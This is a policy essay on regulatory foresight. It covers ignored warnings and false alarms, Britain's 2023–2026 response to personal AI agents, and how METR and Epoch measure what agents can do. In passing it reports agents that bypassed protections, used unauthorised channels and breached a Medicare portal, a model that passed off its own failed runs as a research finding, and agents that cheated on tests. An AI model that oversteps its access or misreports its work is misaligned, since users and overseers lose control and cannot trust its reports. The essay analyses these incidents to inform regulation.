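The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume (2001) contained 14 case studies. The second (2013) added more, two of which show how long the delays can be.

At a 1925 hearing in the United States, many experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably damage people's health. An alcohol additive worked equally well, but the industry chose lead. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Europe did not finish until 2005. For decades there was hardly any independent research, so officials relied on information from the industry and the scientists it paid.

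The second case is Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning that can cause severe disability or death. Japanese officials identified it in 1956 and attributed it to waste from a Chisso chemical factory. The government put industrial growth first and neither stopped the pollution nor banned people from eating the contaminated fish. It accepted that mercury was the cause only in 1968, after Chisso had stopped using the process that produced the mercury.

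These cases are evidence that governments can ignore good warnings for a very long time, but the agency was looking for failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A regulator that learned only from *Late lessons* would conclude that it should nearly always act sooner, without knowing how often warnings turned out to be false.

The agency recognised this gap. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of unnecessary precaution for the 2001 volume, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 cases of alleged overreaction for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They classed a case as a real false alarm if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

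| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms, all American, concerned a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, the use of radiation to preserve food, and swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop regulators from taking warranted precautions.

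The criteria for this count are open to criticism. The analysis first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply, Cox objected that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by sometimes treating a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. Cox argued that such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, complained on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" is a subjective judgement.

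The 32 undecided cases make the result less certain. In the unlikely event that all of them turned out to be harmless and to have been regulated, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the total.

Hansen and Tickner are inconsistent about what counts as a regulatory false alarm. They count America's reluctance to approve food irradiation as one, but say the halt in building American nuclear plants could be excluded because no formal rule imposed it.

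An even bigger problem is how the 88 cases were selected. Most come from a few books by people who thought society was overreacting and who picked examples that would interest readers, so a dull, unnecessary rule that nobody wrote about would not appear. The review is good evidence that many popular examples of overreaction are weak, but it doesn't show what share of precautionary rules are unnecessary, or whether false alarms are rarer than ignored warnings.

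### A fast response to a false alarm

In the swine flu case, the American government did almost everything that the British government failed to do after Cygnus. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died. By 24 March, President Gerald Ford had consulted leading experts and decided to vaccinate the entire population. Congress approved the money with little debate.

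The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December the authorities knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the evidence suggested that vaccinated people were more likely to develop it. The government suspended the programme. It had spent over $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much.

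Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew. But one member of the government's advisory committee suggested an alternative, making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. A few committee members considered this informally and rejected it because they thought people would die while the vaccine was being distributed.

This is the choice between strict rules now and staged rules, and it depended on how quickly the authorities could respond. If they had been able to distribute the vaccine faster, they could have waited for better evidence. They also had reasons to reconsider once the programme was under way, since a small British trial and an American study on monkeys both suggested that the virus was mild.

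### What went with timely action

The table compares the cases in which an organised warning system, study or exercise was involved, along with the 1976 vaccination programme.

| Case | Warning and response | In time? | Legal duty to respond | Named decision-maker | Narrow remit | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation | Discussed May 2010; rules October 2015 | Yes, because of the existing ban | No | Yes | Yes | Request to the government |
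| New drugs in the EU | 15 to 20 months from assessment to national deadline | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Report on a substance |
| High-speed trading | Report October 2012; EU rules January 2018 | No | No | Not for a British study | Fairly | Flash Crash |
| Exercise Cygnus | Exercise October 2016; work unfinished January 2020 | No | No | No | No | None before Covid-19 |
| Swine flu in the US | Outbreak January 1976; decision March 1976 | Fast but unnecessary | No | Yes | Yes | Fort Dix outbreak |

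In these cases, action was faster or more reliable where there was a named decision-maker. The health secretary asked the HFEA for its reviews, and the government used them. After Cygnus, two departments shared responsibility and reported to a subcommittee that had stopped meeting. The British Treasury sponsored the trading study, but the main decisions were the EU's to make. Foresight teams should check early that their client has the power to act.

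**A legal duty to respond** existed only in the EU's drug system, so the evidence for it comes from one case. There are good reasons to think it helps. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1987 argument that agencies have an incentive not to acknowledge a danger, because the public will then expect action and may ask why it didn't come sooner. A duty to reply by a fixed date makes it harder for an agency to stay silent. It doesn't guarantee a good reply, and the 2021 assessment shows that the process can still take much longer than its deadlines suggest.

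A narrow remit also looks helpful. It is easier to decide on one fertility technique or one chemical than to prepare a whole country for a pandemic. But the narrower the question, the more a planner may miss. Cygnus had both problems. Its follow-up was too broad for anyone to take responsibility for, and its narrow scenario meant that all the work was based on the wrong disease. A regulator could instead scan widely and then give each team one decision to prepare.

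**A triggering event** came before action in every case except Cygnus, where there was no event and the work lapsed. South Korea's response to MERS fits the same pattern. This is a problem for foresight because the most persuasive event is often the harm that planners hoped to prevent. Events can also mislead, as the Fort Dix outbreak did in 1976 and the mild pandemic did in 2009. Administrative triggers in the table, such as an application or an official report, are more useful because they can prompt a decision before anything goes wrong. Some laws use a numerical threshold for this purpose.

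Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, because four features that are each present or absent can occur in 16 combinations, and the table contains only a few of them. Narrow remits and named decision-makers also appear together, perhaps because it is easy to put one person in charge of a small problem. Cost may also explain part of the difference, since preparing hospitals and laboratories for a pandemic costs a government much more than permitting a fertility treatment, and it competes with more urgent work.

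The table's verdicts on timeliness also depend on debatable judgements. A reader would reach different verdicts by dating the warning about high-speed trading to the Flash Crash, or by counting the children born with mitochondrial disease during the British reviews as a harm of delay.

These cases are better evidence against general claims than for them. Cygnus shows that a well-run exercise with a clear conclusion and the prime minister's attention is not enough to produce action. The 1976 programme shows that a government with an obvious decision-maker, a narrow task and plenty of money can act quickly and still do the wrong thing. A regulator designing its own process could reasonably name a decision-maker and set a deadline for a reply, since both steps take little effort and could plausibly help, but there is much less support for expecting them to work on their own.

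## Foresight and action on AI agents: Britain from 2023 to 2026

British officials were studying AI agents before most of the public could use one. Companies have since released agents to the public, so we can compare what the officials expected with what happened, and see what regulators did in the meantime.

The table sets the foresight beside the launches of two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

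| Date | British government and regulators | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| April–September 2023 | GO-Science researches its first AI scenarios | |
| October 2023 | GO-Science publishes short versions of them | |
| April 2025 | GO-Science publishes the full scenarios report | |
| June 2025 | The ICO promises to study agents | |
| Autumn 2025 | The DRCF opens an advice service on agents and calls for views | |
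| 8 January 2026 | The ICO publishes its four scenarios | Few large deployments, in the ICO's view |
| March 2026 | The CMA issues guidance on agents (9 March) and the DRCF a foresight paper (31 March) | |
| June 2026 | GO-Science publishes revised scenarios | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal |
| September 2026 | | Meta launches Muse in North America; OpenAI launches Dots |
| 8 October 2026 | The ICO announces enquiries about agents and a call for evidence | |
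| 30 October 2026 | The four DRCF regulators publish a joint statement | |
| 16 November 2026 | The same four write to ministers | |
| 24 November 2026 | The ICO, FCA and CMA comment on the launch of Muse | Muse reaches Britain |
| December 2026 | | OpenAI offers Dots on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide |

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) gives the date of the ICO's report, and the firm's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) gives the date of the CMA's guidance. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* gives the date of the DRCF's paper.

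Officials published most of this foresight fairly quickly. GO-Science included short versions of its first scenarios in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, soon after finishing the research, although the full report took another eighteen months. The DRCF's *Call for Views* closed on 6 November 2025, and the resulting paper came out less than five months later. But nearly all the public pressure on companies selling agents came after September 2026, when nearly all the foresight had already been published. In the six months between the DRCF's paper and the ICO's enquiries, the regulators mainly published more plans and horizon scans.

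### What the ICO foresaw and what it missed

The ICO picked the right subject. In January it named several new risks, including the concentration of personal information in assistants, agents that process more data than a task needs, and the unintended use of sensitive data such as health records. The Irish regulator raised similar concerns with companies in the autumn. The ICO's scenario "Just good enough to be everywhere" was especially close to later events in one detail, describing companies that trained better models on the requests and outputs of their early agents. By late 2026, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read.

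The timing was less accurate. The scenarios looked two to five years ahead, to between 2028 and 2031, but Muse reached the British public in ten and a half months. The ICO wrote in the *Introduction* to its report that agents might, in the long term, anticipate what people need and buy it unprompted. By the autumn, Dots was already looking for savings without being asked, although it still needed the user's approval to act on them.

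Progress in language models did not slow or stop, although some of the people the ICO interviewed thought it might in the short to medium term. Others said agents were changing so fast that they were hard to predict beyond two years, which was good advice and a reason to doubt a five-year horizon.

The more serious gap in the ICO's grid was the combination of powerful agents and poor control. The ICO assumed that highly capable agents would come with better means of managing them. In October it was asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Stan reports that agents had in some cases bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and that some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

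The ICO also declined to assume that agents would radically advance AI research and so increase capability exponentially. Agents have since become useful researchers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks about AI. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 human experts. METR found that models are still poor at designing new tests of AI.

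Skill at research tasks doesn't prove that the whole field has sped up. METR's figures for the length of software task that leading models can complete doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026, so growth on this measure was already exponential before the ICO's report came out. The rise from twelve hours in February 2026 to a working week of about 40 hours was fewer than two further doublings and took most of the rest of 2026. These figures are too rough to rule out an acceleration, but they don't show one. The ICO's assumption has not been disproved in its first year, though it would be a poor basis for planning as far ahead as 2031.

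### How the government's scenarios changed

GO-Science repeated its exercise with the same method in June 2026, so the revision directly shows how expectations had changed. It replaced "AI Disappoints", one of the five earlier scenarios. Slow Burn and Open Frontier still represent slow progress, but "slow" now means that AI is well ahead of where it was in mid-2026.

The ICO's "Scarce, simple agents" scenario, in which the technology fails to live up to its marketing, rests on much the same idea as GO-Science's "AI Disappoints". GO-Science dropped its scenario only five months after the ICO published "Scarce, simple agents". Neither body was careless, since GO-Science had more evidence by June and was looking at AI in general. But the change suggests that a regulator should check its low-end scenarios at least once a year.

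GO-Science now separates job losses from adoption, so officials can also explore a future where most firms use AI and few replace their staff. This matters less to a regulator of agents than the higher minimum level of adoption, because the number of agents in use affects the regulator's workload whether or not anyone loses a job.

### The joint statement and the letter

The joint statement of 30 October explained how existing law applies to personal agents and what each regulator was doing about them. It covered competition, consumer and data protection law, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which draws on press and legal summaries of both documents. The statement's central point was that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy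 it".

Seventeen days later, the heads of the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and for business, and the Minister for AI. They called personal agents a step change in how people use AI, and saw benefits, such as saving people money on everyday purchases. They expected firms to do the following before a launch:

- check whether the service needs authorisation or registration;
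- assess its risks, especially fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading advice or decisions;
- keep users in control and explain the risks that are specific to agents;
- avoid weakening the systems that the agent connects to.

Firms would also have to reassess the product whenever they changed it, which is sensible for agents because an update can suddenly give an existing product new abilities. The regulators also addressed banks, telecoms companies and others that make deals with agent providers. A bank still owes its customers the same duties when they act through an agent.

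The letter also contained a complaint that, although some firms had talked to the regulators early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

Much of this resembles the DRCF's March paper. Lewis Silkin's summary of that paper includes real human involvement in important decisions, access to data on a need-to-know basis, and telling consumers clearly that they are dealing with an agent. By November, the regulators expected firms to do what they had offered for debate in March. This is some evidence that the foresight work shaped their position, though lawyers could have drawn up a similar list from the existing rules alone.

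### What the foresight changed

The clearest change was in coordination. By November, four regulators with different powers had agreed on one account of the law and one set of expectations. They had worked together on agents for a year, through the advice service, the call for views and the March paper. Without that work, they would probably have taken longer to agree, and companies might have received four separate letters.

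Guidance has come more slowly. The ICO's *Next steps*, published with the January report, promised workshops with industry, a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and consultations on updated guidance. The law firm Slaughter and May expected the code during 2026 (*ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*). In May the ICO (2026) added dedicated guidance on agents to its plans for the next twelve months. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO did set out initial expectations for consumer agents that month. The CMA was quicker and had guidance in place more than eight months before Muse reached Britain.

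The ICO's May plan answered a January request from two secretaries of state, who had asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe AI innovation and for yearly progress reports (Kendall and Kyle, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The ICO's deadline was the end of May, and it replied on the 29th. Much as in the EU's drug system, a dated request from someone with authority produced a dated answer. However, the ministers had asked how regulators would enable innovation, so the plan responded more to the government's growth policy than to the four scenarios.

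The foresight did not lead to new powers. The letter contained no new rules, and the regulators said they would use their existing powers.

Meta made one useful concession by agreeing to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. This resembles the first step of staged rules, in which light duties produce evidence. But because the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably leave it, and developers of rival agents need not join.

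The scenarios probably did not lead to the scheme. The ICO had been supervising developers of large AI models since 2025, in a programme that covered eleven companies, including Meta. That working relationship more likely explains Meta's cooperation than a foresight report does. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, also did not mention the scenarios in the statement on Muse.

### In time, or still asking?

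Supporters of the British approach can argue that existing law already covered agents. No company launching an agent in November could credibly claim it didn't know that data protection, consumer and financial law applied. The ICO had spoken to Meta about its responsibilities before it launched Muse. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three regulators commented that day, including the CMA on consumer law.

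Britain passes the test of having a binding rule before the harm it could prevent, but it would have passed without any foresight, because the laws are older than the agents. The foresight should get credit only for making those laws clearer or easier to enforce.

The record is weaker here. The regulators complained about firms' lack of openness only eight days before Muse arrived. The ICO's six-week call for evidence on agents, which opened around 8 October, would have closed about five days before the launch, leaving almost no time to use the answers. The DRCF had asked in March when a shopping assistant needs FCA authorisation, and that question was also still open. On launch day the FCA told technology firms to assess whether their agents provided regulated services, such as financial advice or payments, and to contact regulators if so, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse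 launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). The FCA added that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. The warning was firm, but the developer still had to work out whether its agent needed authorisation.

The critical reading is therefore more convincing on guidance, and the favourable one on coordination. Companies can keep their launch plans to themselves, so better foresight would not have solved the problem of late contact. A duty to notify regulators before launching an agent that can spend money or read private messages would solve it more directly. If this duty needs an act of Parliament, work on it has to start long before the products arrive, and the January scenarios would have been a good reason to begin.

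The government was further behind than the regulators. The day after the regulators' letter, Tom Loosemore, a former Government Digital Service official, gave the score as "Regulators 2 – 0 Government". Loosemore knew of no senior figure who had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, and warned that waiting would let large technology companies set the terms. This is one person's account, but the concern is reasonable, because an agent's mistake in a benefits claim could do more damage than buying the wrong product. The letter went to four ministers, which leaves it unclear who should deal with a problem that falls between their departments.

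### Ireland and Australia

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, described some weeks of talks with these companies. Several had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC told them that this would break EU data protection law, and they committed not to do it. It was also worried about people who write to someone with an agent, since they probably don't know that software may read their messages.

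The Irish result is more concrete than Meta's scheme with the ICO, because it stopped a planned practice instead of providing information about one. It also came within weeks under existing law, which supports the British view that new rules are not always necessary. A definite statement of what the law forbids helped. But training on personal data is a familiar problem that regulators had already argued over with the same companies. The commitments don't cover agents that make bad purchases or exceed their instructions, and the Commission still has to check that the companies honour them.

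Australia acted after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning new rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

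As with the Flash Crash and South Korea's MERS outbreak, an event prompted a government to do more than a report had. Australia was fortunate that its event was small. The three months of silence are perhaps the most useful part of the case for planners elsewhere. A government can't respond to a warning sign that only the company has seen, so a duty to report serious incidents may be worth having before any stricter rule. Australia's plans are not yet rules, and it is too early to tell whether it will act faster than Britain.

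### Which future arrived?

The ICO meant its scenarios to help decision makers recognise which future they were heading towards. In January 2026, Britain was close to "Scarce, simple agents", in which technology companies do not push agents on ordinary users. That scenario no longer fits, because Meta gives Muse away and OpenAI took nine weeks to move Dots to a cheaper plan. "Ubiquitous agents" doesn't fit yet either. In that scenario, people use reliable agents nearly everywhere, but by early December Muse had been available in Britain for less than two weeks.

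The "Agents in waiting" scenario arguably fits in three respects. Agents can now do far more than the chatbots of January, questions of liability remain open, and the ICO's enquiries concern a few complicated incidents. It fits less well on uptake, because the scenario's users are mostly specialists and Muse is a mass-market product. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some may not use it regularly, but its users are clearly not confined to research laboratories.

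Late 2026 most resembles an early stage of the scenario "Just good enough to be everywhere". Several signs the ICO listed for this scenario have appeared. Companies are releasing agents aggressively and building them into existing software, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Workspace. They also wanted to train models on the data that agents handle. Websites are reacting to automated visitors. KBY Technologies cites reports that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site and that United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots. The known incidents involve agents that overstepped their limits, so the harm comes more from agents failing than from agents working as intended, as the scenario predicts.

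The match is imperfect, because agents are much more capable than the scenario allows and are not yet everywhere in Britain. GO-Science expects the future to combine elements of several of its scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another, and the same is probably true of the ICO's scenarios. Britain will be heading for "Ubiquitous agents" if agents become reliable while their use keeps growing, but "Agents in waiting" will look like the better description if people try them and give up. To tell these two futures apart, a regulator would need to know how often agents fail and how many people still use them after the first month.

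## Measuring what agents can do

How often an agent fails depends heavily on the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, but it included too much information when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style. A regulator therefore has to decide which abilities matter before it can tell whether agents are improving.

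### What makes a good indicator

A capability indicator should change when a particular harm becomes more likely. Tests of whether agents can find security flaws are relevant to cybercrime, while a consumer regulator would learn more from how often sellers can persuade a shopping agent to accept a bad deal.

A measure of what agents can do should also change early. Complaints arrive after people have lost money, but evaluators can test a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published a summary on 9 November (METR, 2026). A regulator that relied on the summary would have received this information almost seven weeks late.

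The measure should be independent of the company whose product it covers. METR did that evaluation unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. Anthropic gave METR much more internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping rival developers, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened. Still, outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust, which a regulator with the power to demand the full version would not have to do.

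Finally, the measure should be hard to game. A developer can train a model on the questions in a test, or on similar ones, and raise its score without making it much more useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some questions under strict access controls and replacing others every month. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. These steps help, but a developer can still train on similar tasks without seeing the private ones.

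No existing measure does well on all four counts. The computing power used to train a model, which some laws use as a threshold, is available early but is a poor guide to any particular harm.

### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known measure of agents' capability is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

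1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A computer scores the results, and staff review attempts that look like cheating.
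3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has this form:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (time horizon ÷ length of task)^k

The exponent *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

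METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more short tasks. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but jobs such as paying bills do need reliability of around 99%.

An agent with a twelve-hour time horizon can handle tasks that take people about twelve hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps regulators a little, because consistent failures are easier to find in testing than random ones.

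The people METR timed were also new to each project. Someone who already knew the software would probably finish sooner, so a twelve-hour task in METR's collection might take a company's own staff less time.

### The latest value and its margin of error

METR's November 2026 update estimated that leading models succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 40 hours, a full working week. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons still holds, these models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about seven hours.

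The margin of error can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the twelve-hour figure from February, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide mainly because there were few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks used for that estimate took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer ones.

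The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The real gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may therefore be much narrower than published, and the seven-hour figure could be too low.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The critique argues against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks.

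In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another critical post, a METR contributor agreed that the intervals were large and that Opus 4.6 was beyond what the tasks could measure accurately. But the contributor also pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for every model, so differences between models are generally significant.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports that defence. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. On this evidence, regulators can trust the trend more than any single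 horizon estimate.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

The pace follows from GO-Science's two figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026:

720 minutes ÷ 4 minutes = 180-fold growth

log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 doublings

23 months ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

METR itself estimates slower growth. It originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024, and in January 2026 it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. At that pace, 4 minutes would have grown to less than three hours by February 2026, well short of twelve hours.

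Part of the difference arises because METR fits a trend to many models, while the calculation above uses only two. An error in either one therefore directly affects the result. The doubling time could be from 2.3 to 3.6 months if the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is replaced with the ends of its confidence interval.

The starting point is also unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. The rise from 4 to 30 minutes makes up almost three of the 7.5 doublings and was probably the easiest part.

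The two estimates also cover different periods. METR's starts in 2023 and was published just before the twelve-hour result. Progress was speeding up during this time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Since February the horizon appears to have grown more slowly, from 12 hours to about 40 in nine months, or one doubling every five months. The February estimate may simply have been too high. By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment relied partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests.

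An index like this also has problems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can usually rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another, which makes it hard to tell whether progress is speeding up. A combined score can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points when it came out, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering by 167 to 164. The time horizon at least has a unit people understand, although Fithian's result shows that a tenfold increase can be a small or a large advance, depending on the starting point.

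Planners would be safer using a range of doubling times, about three to five months, than any single figure. Over an eighteen-month response time, doubling every three months means 64-fold growth, while doubling every five months means about 12-fold growth, so the choice of doubling time would greatly affect any threshold.

### Tests on office work

Epoch's tests are closer to what employers want. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks, such as planning a research project, and marked the results against the standards it applies to its own staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average in October 2026.

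That does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a careless reader might have believed.

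Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the next generation also fell short, with none of six models meeting Epoch's standard for employees.

ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays to test whether agents can handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

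Both tests are more relevant to agents at work than METR's, but Epoch's covers only one organisation, and marking the results by hand is slow. A financial regulator could copy the approach on a small scale. It might write twenty realistic requests from bank customers, have experienced staff set the standard for a good result, and give the same requests to each major agent every three months.

### Tests of cheating and improper action

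A capable agent can do harm by breaking rules, so a regulator also needs to know how often agents cheat or act without permission. Capability tests already produce some of this evidence. For example, METR uses software and staff to flag attempts in which an agent may have cheated, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

A regulator could ask evaluators for the share of attempts in which each model cheated, and use it to choose which products to examine first.

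Such a rate would not predict harm, because the evaluator chooses the tasks, and ordinary requests may offer fewer or different chances to cheat. Cheating on a programming exercise is also less serious than moving a customer's money without permission. Even a low rate, however, can produce many incidents. If an agent handled ten million tasks a month and acted improperly in 1% of them, it would act improperly in 100,000 tasks a month. A regulator would need to combine the rate with figures on use and some measure of how serious each action was.

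### The AI Security Institute's evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for the British government. It is not part of an AI company, so it should find it easier to be independent than an evaluator whose text a developer can edit. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prioritise more evaluation of this kind. Regulators can presumably get more detail from the Institute than the public can, and the ICO was already asking it about recent tests in October.

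GO-Science, which prepared its 2026 scenarios with the Institute, expects the performance and safety of AI systems to become harder to evaluate as the systems grow more capable.

A regulator should also check what the researchers told a model to do. If they told it to break out of a closed computer environment, for example, the result shows whether the model can escape when instructed, but not how often an agent would try to escape during a task such as booking a holiday.

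### What the tests miss

Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often *saturate* within two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. It can happen faster. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

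Adding new tasks can restore some precision. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But changing a test can also make new results incomparable with earlier ones, so evaluators should run several models on both the old and new versions.

Some tests are faulty from the start. In October 2026, Epoch reviewed eight tests, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to decide on the other four. METR also made an error in its modeling, and in March it cut its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting it. That error alone could have triggered a rule with a 13-hour threshold.

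**Software tasks are a poor stand-in for all work.** METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to using the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

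The gap may be very large even in technical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply that the figure for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

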